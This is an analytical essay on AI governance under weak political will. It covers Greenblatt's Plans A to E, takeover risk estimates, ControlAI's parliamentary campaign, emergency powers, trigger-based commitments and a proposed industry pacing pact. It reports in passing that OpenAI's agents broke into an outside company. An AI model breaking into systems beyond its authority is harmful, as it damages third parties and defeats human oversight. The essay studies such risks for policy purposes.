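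Evidence beyond METR's tasks also suggests that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. In November METR reported on internal data from Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the change. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

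Benchmarks may exaggerate how useful AI is at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times his figure for OpenAI. That gap is about five doublings, so if he is right, legislators have 20 months more than the benchmarks suggest if each doubling takes four months, or 35 months more if it takes seven. He also argues that performance on real tasks is improving more slowly, which would give legislators even more time.

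This is a good reason to doubt precise dates for superintelligence, but a weaker reason to worry less about the lag between alarm and law. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July, however well or badly they do office work on average. Even without knowing a model's exact time horizon, legislators can see that a law drafted for one generation of models will probably govern a much more capable one.

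How much a delay matters depends on what the law contains. A duty to report incidents or submit to an audit can apply to new models without amendment. A list of dangerous abilities or a compute threshold goes out of date, so officials need the power to change it quickly.

### Can emergency powers fill the gap?

Governments sometimes act before a new law is passed. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order on Anthropic's models led the company to suspend them for everyone. If a model did something frightening, officials could try to stop it within days, and legislators could write permanent rules later.

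This is the best answer to the delay in passing laws, but it is fast because it relies on older laws. The Commerce Department could use export controls against Anthropic because Congress had already given it the authority, most recently in a 2018 law. President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills failed because no such law authorized it. As of early December 2026, no American statute clearly let an official halt the training of a model inside a company.

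Emergency orders are also easy to reverse. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days. The median wait for a new rule is 22 months. Keeping a model suspended that long under the FRONTIER Act would take eight orders in a row, and the company would meanwhile be losing money and complaining to the White House.

An order from Washington doesn't bind developers in China, and it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Officials also have to find out that something is wrong, which took OpenAI itself about a week in July. An emergency order can't supply trained testers, or a standard for when a suspended model is safe to switch back on. The 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months even though engineers knew what had failed. An AI regulator that stopped a model tomorrow might have to choose between keeping it off indefinitely and accepting the developer's word that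 the problem was fixed.

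## What can be done if political will is weak or late?

New laws take a long time to pass, and emergency orders work only if an existing law allows them. People who worry about AI therefore have to decide what to do while most governments are doing very little. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, has sorted the options by how much political will each needs.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

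*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of political will and what people could do at each about misalignment, which is when an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Greenblatt uses "political will" more broadly than most political scientists do, to include willingness inside AI companies as well as in governments.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained for safety work | What they do with it |
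|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Run a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, its lead over its rivals | Work on safety, then hand over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Use limited computing power to get safety research done and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
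| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create more political will |

In Plans C and D, the "handover" means letting AI systems do the work of making later AI systems safe. It is a gamble on the first systems being trustworthy.

The AI Futures Project uses the same letters for slightly different plans. Its Plan B involves sabotaging rival projects, and its Plan D is simply a race, as *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* explains. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project considers Plan D the most likely path, at 25 to 50 per cent.

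Guidance for the less hopeful plans is also less finished. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on its scenario for Plan A. For Plan C, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have drafted a roadmap for a responsible company, with notes on how the company's decisions should change if events unfold unexpectedly. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the roadmap comes with a warning that it is "a very rough draft".

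### Is political will the main bottleneck?

In 2025 Greenblatt put the risk that AI systems would take control from people at 7 per cent under Plan A, about 45 per cent under Plan D and 75 per cent under Plan E. By these estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove about 84 per cent of the risk, but only if Plan A were nearly ideal. In later figures for AI 2040, he kept Plan D at about 45 per cent but raised Plan A to about 19 per cent, so the same move would remove 58 per cent of the risk. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

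Some campaigners conclude from such figures that political will is now the main bottleneck in AI safety. They point out that companies and governments neglect well-known precautions. SaferAI, a French organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practices from across the industry would have scored 59 per cent without any new research. Similarly, the United States still did not require screening of synthetic DNA orders in mid-2026, although experts had recommended it for years and the White House's AI Action Plan had mentioned it.

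These examples show that more political will would help, but neither they nor Greenblatt's figures show that it is the main bottleneck. The figures are one person's tentative judgement, and his estimate for Plan A more than doubled in less than a year. They also compare worlds that differ in more than political will. Governments would probably sign a strong agreement only if the danger had become obvious, and companies would then be more careful too. Part of the gap between 45 and 19 per cent may come from that extra care, which a campaign for an agreement would not have caused.

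The estimates also leave out the cost of creating political will. If a campaign moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall risk would fall by 0.26 percentage points, using the later figures. If the same money went to safety teams inside companies and cut the risk under Plan D from 45 to 44 per cent, the overall risk would fall by 0.25 to 0.5 points, assuming Plan D has a 25 to 50 per cent chance of happening. The second project looks about as good or better, but nobody knows whether the two results would cost the same.

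The bottleneck may also be inside the companies. If the 75 per cent estimate for Plan E still holds, going from almost nobody to a small team of concerned staff would reduce the risk by 30 percentage points. Going from that team to an international agreement would reduce it by another 26. Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and stressed the role of company staff and leaders.

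A better argument for campaigning is that few people do it. The former director of an advocacy group estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had about 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, so an extra advocate may well achieve more than an extra researcher. But advocacy can backfire if it spreads alarm without a clear request. OpenAI's founders, for example, were worried about advanced AI and about Google controlling it, and they responded by starting another competitor.

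### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*, has tried to build political will before any disaster. In September 2024 it began briefing British parliamentarians and asking them to support a short statement. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them with staff only. Of the people it briefed, 42 per cent were members of the House of Commons and 35 per cent were members of the House of Lords. Most of the others came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

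Signatories to the statement say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were in Westminster, roughly 6 per cent of the two houses. That is a lot for a small organisation that relied almost entirely on approaching strangers. But signing was easy, especially for Labour members, whose own party had made the promise.

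Some supporters went further. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada's parliament. In February 2026 the Labour peer Philip Hunt called for Britain to lead a moratorium on superintelligence. More than ten British MPs backed an amendment that would let the government order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI had advised on the amendment.

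The group had also written a complete bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and given it to the prime minister's office, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The bill's definition of superintelligence, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. The bill would ban such systems and let the government monitor and restrict the technologies that lead to them.

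A definition based on what a system can do won't go out of date as quickly as a compute threshold. But an official would have to decide, before any attempt, whether a model could defeat the government, and developers would dispute nearly every such decision.

More than 70 members of the two houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Ministers also rejected an emergency "kill switch". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law, and that members often use them to pressure ministers.

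ControlAI claimed in May 2026, in The Spectator Australia's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, that "there is political will for action in Westminster", even if the prime minister's office had not caught up. This was premature by Post, Raile and Raile's definition of political will, which requires enough decision makers to be committed. A British government normally controls a majority in the Commons and most of its timetable, so a few dozen willing backbenchers can start a debate but can't pass a law.

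Supporters don't all want the same thing either. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, says in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) that success would mean recognising superintelligence as a threat, adding guardrails and making "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. A minister could fund British AI without recognising the threat or adding guardrails.

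Burnham's position had moved by the end of November. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and that Britain would use its year leading the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI, which he hopes leaders will sign in November 2027. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he cited the AI Security Institute, which believes AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

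ControlAI may have made it easier for Burnham to say this, but he credited his own experts. If his account is fair, state capacity helped to create political will. Britain set up the institute in 2023 to test models, and three years later its assessment gave the prime minister a reason to act that he could not easily dismiss as lobbying. But the compact is only a promise to negotiate until others agree on its contents, and President Trump has rejected international guardrails.

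### Preparing for a crisis before it comes

A government that isn't ready to restrain AI can still prepare to do so. Preparation costs less than a halt and offends fewer companies, and it makes officials more likely to have something useful to do if a policy window opens.

Drafting a law in advance is the easiest step. Sobel's bill and the American Kill Switch Act were ready when the July breach attracted attention. But drafts can have flaws that nobody notices until the law is needed, as the Kill Switch Act's exception for tests shows. Lawmakers could check each draft against past incidents and a few imaginary ones, asking who would have had to report what, which official could have acted, and how soon.

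Staff take longer to recruit and train. A licensing agency can't train hundreds of model testers in the month after a disaster, but it could call up people who had trained earlier and gone back to other jobs, as armies do with reservists. Incident reports would give these people cases to practise on, and would help officials recognise an unusual failure by showing them what ordinary ones look like.

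Verification technology has the longest lead time. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure chip controls would take three to nine years, so if work started in January 2027, they would be ready between 2030 and 2036. Waiting for a crisis in January 2029 would delay them to between 2032 and 2038. 80,000 Hours lists several devices that engineers could start on now. One is a kit that would let existing chips run AI models for customers but not train new ones. Another would let inspectors audit a data centre without seeing its secrets. Kokotajlo also recommends chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and more AI expertise in government.

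All of this still needs some political will, because somebody has to pay for it when nothing has gone wrong. The American testing centre's budget suggests that even this modest amount of political will is hard to find. A halt would need more, because only a government can order one, whereas a few interested legislators or a private foundation can fund a draft or a prototype.

### Commitments that wait for a trigger

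People can also promise now to act later if a stated condition is met. Such a promise is easier to agree on than immediate action, because nobody has to give anything up yet and some signers will expect the condition never to be met.

A commitment can be conditional on what others do. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. This commits him to very little, because he promised only to advocate a pause and didn't specify which companies and countries had to join or how anyone would check. A treaty can make a conditional commitment binding by taking effect only after certain countries have ratified it. No member then has to go first, but any one of those countries can block the treaty by not ratifying it.

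The other type concerns the technology. For example, a law could require a company to suspend training if its agents broke into outside systems, and to resume only after an independent review. OpenAI would have met the condition for suspension in July. A condition based on deaths would not have applied, and one based on METR's time horizon would be hard to use because the measurements have become too uncertain. It also matters who decides whether the condition has been met, since a company has a strong incentive to find that it hasn't.

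Even a clear trigger in a binding law can fail, because lawmakers can later change the law. In 2011 the US Congress agreed that automatic spending cuts would begin if a special committee could not find savings. The committee failed and the cuts started in 2013, but Congress loosened the resulting limits four times by 2019. Lawmakers could weaken an automatic pause on AI in the same way, but they would have to vote publicly to resume development, which now continues if they do nothing.

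### A pact between companies

Three state legislators have proposed a way for companies to act while governments catch up. On 4 September 2026, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading AI companies to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing (MAP) framework. The companies would set the terms together, and independent third parties would check that the companies followed them.

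The three men, who wrote their states' AI safety laws, called the July attack a warning shot and said that AI was likely to move faster than "the current speed of government action", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did not want the pact to replace state, federal or international rules.

A pact could start within weeks because only a handful of companies would have to agree. Outside checks would also address what makes each company reluctant to slow down alone. Eight days after the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive also called for pacing, so at least one company was interested in the general idea.

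But the legislators left the hardest question, how fast is too fast, to the companies that profit from speed. A company could leave the pact when it became expensive, and developers who never joined could catch up. American companies might also need protection from antitrust law. The pact would be more credible if a government made it a condition of its own contracts, or if lawmakers threatened stricter rules if it collapsed. Wiener will be better placed to make that threat from January, when he takes his seat in Congress.

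### Plans that can lose an assumption

If a plan depends on eight independent assumptions, each 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is only 43 per cent. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says he first thought the AI Futures Project's plan needed too many unlikely things to go right. He decided that this mostly reflected the difficulty of the problem, and he still thinks the plan is good. Another reader in the same piece asked for "more nimble plans".

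One answer is to choose measures that would be useful in several futures.

| Preparation | If companies act alone | If the US acts alone | If the US and China agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government model testers | Advise companies that let them in | Staff a licensing agency | Help to set shared limits |
| Incident reporting | Warns rivals about common faults | Shows regulators which rules failed | Gives the two governments facts to exchange |
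| Verification devices | Check a pact like MAP | Check American developers | Check both countries |
| Chip register | Little use | Helps to enforce export controls | Essential for a compute limit |
| Draft treaty | No use | Little use | Saves months of negotiation |

The first three are useful in every column. A draft treaty is useful in only one, but it takes so little work to write that this is hardly a drawback.

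A large plan can also be useful if governments carry out only part of it. Greenblatt argues that Plan A is fairly robust to partial adoption, because verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if the rest went badly. Nate Soares doubts that the plan would work as written, but he thinks it might produce enough evidence of danger to convince world leaders to shut down frontier development. An immediate worldwide ban is less robust to partial adoption, because a ban that covers half the world's developers may mainly help the other half.

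People who want a ban reply that fallback plans make the main one less likely. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, rejects pacing on these grounds. He also argues, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". If he is right about the danger, delaying superintelligence by two years only delays the disaster by two years. That claim is too strong if researchers could use the two years to make AI safer or governments could use them to agree on a ban. But his political objection doesn't depend on that claim, since ministers have little reason to offer campaigners a law if they know the campaigners will settle for a pact.

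The history of nuclear testing gives this worry some support. Once the 1963 treaty had moved American and Soviet tests underground, the fallout disappeared, and so did much of the public pressure against testing. Governments did not adopt a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it still hasn't come into force. The ozone treaty, by contrast, started with weak limits but grew stronger, because its members could easily tighten them.

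Advocates of a halt therefore have reason to choose fallbacks carefully. A pact that stopped embarrassing break-ins but let companies keep building more capable models could, like the test ban, remove what the public sees and leave the larger danger in place. Compulsory incident reporting would make more of the danger visible, and each serious report would give campaigners another chance to ask for stronger rules, as long as people were still paying attention.
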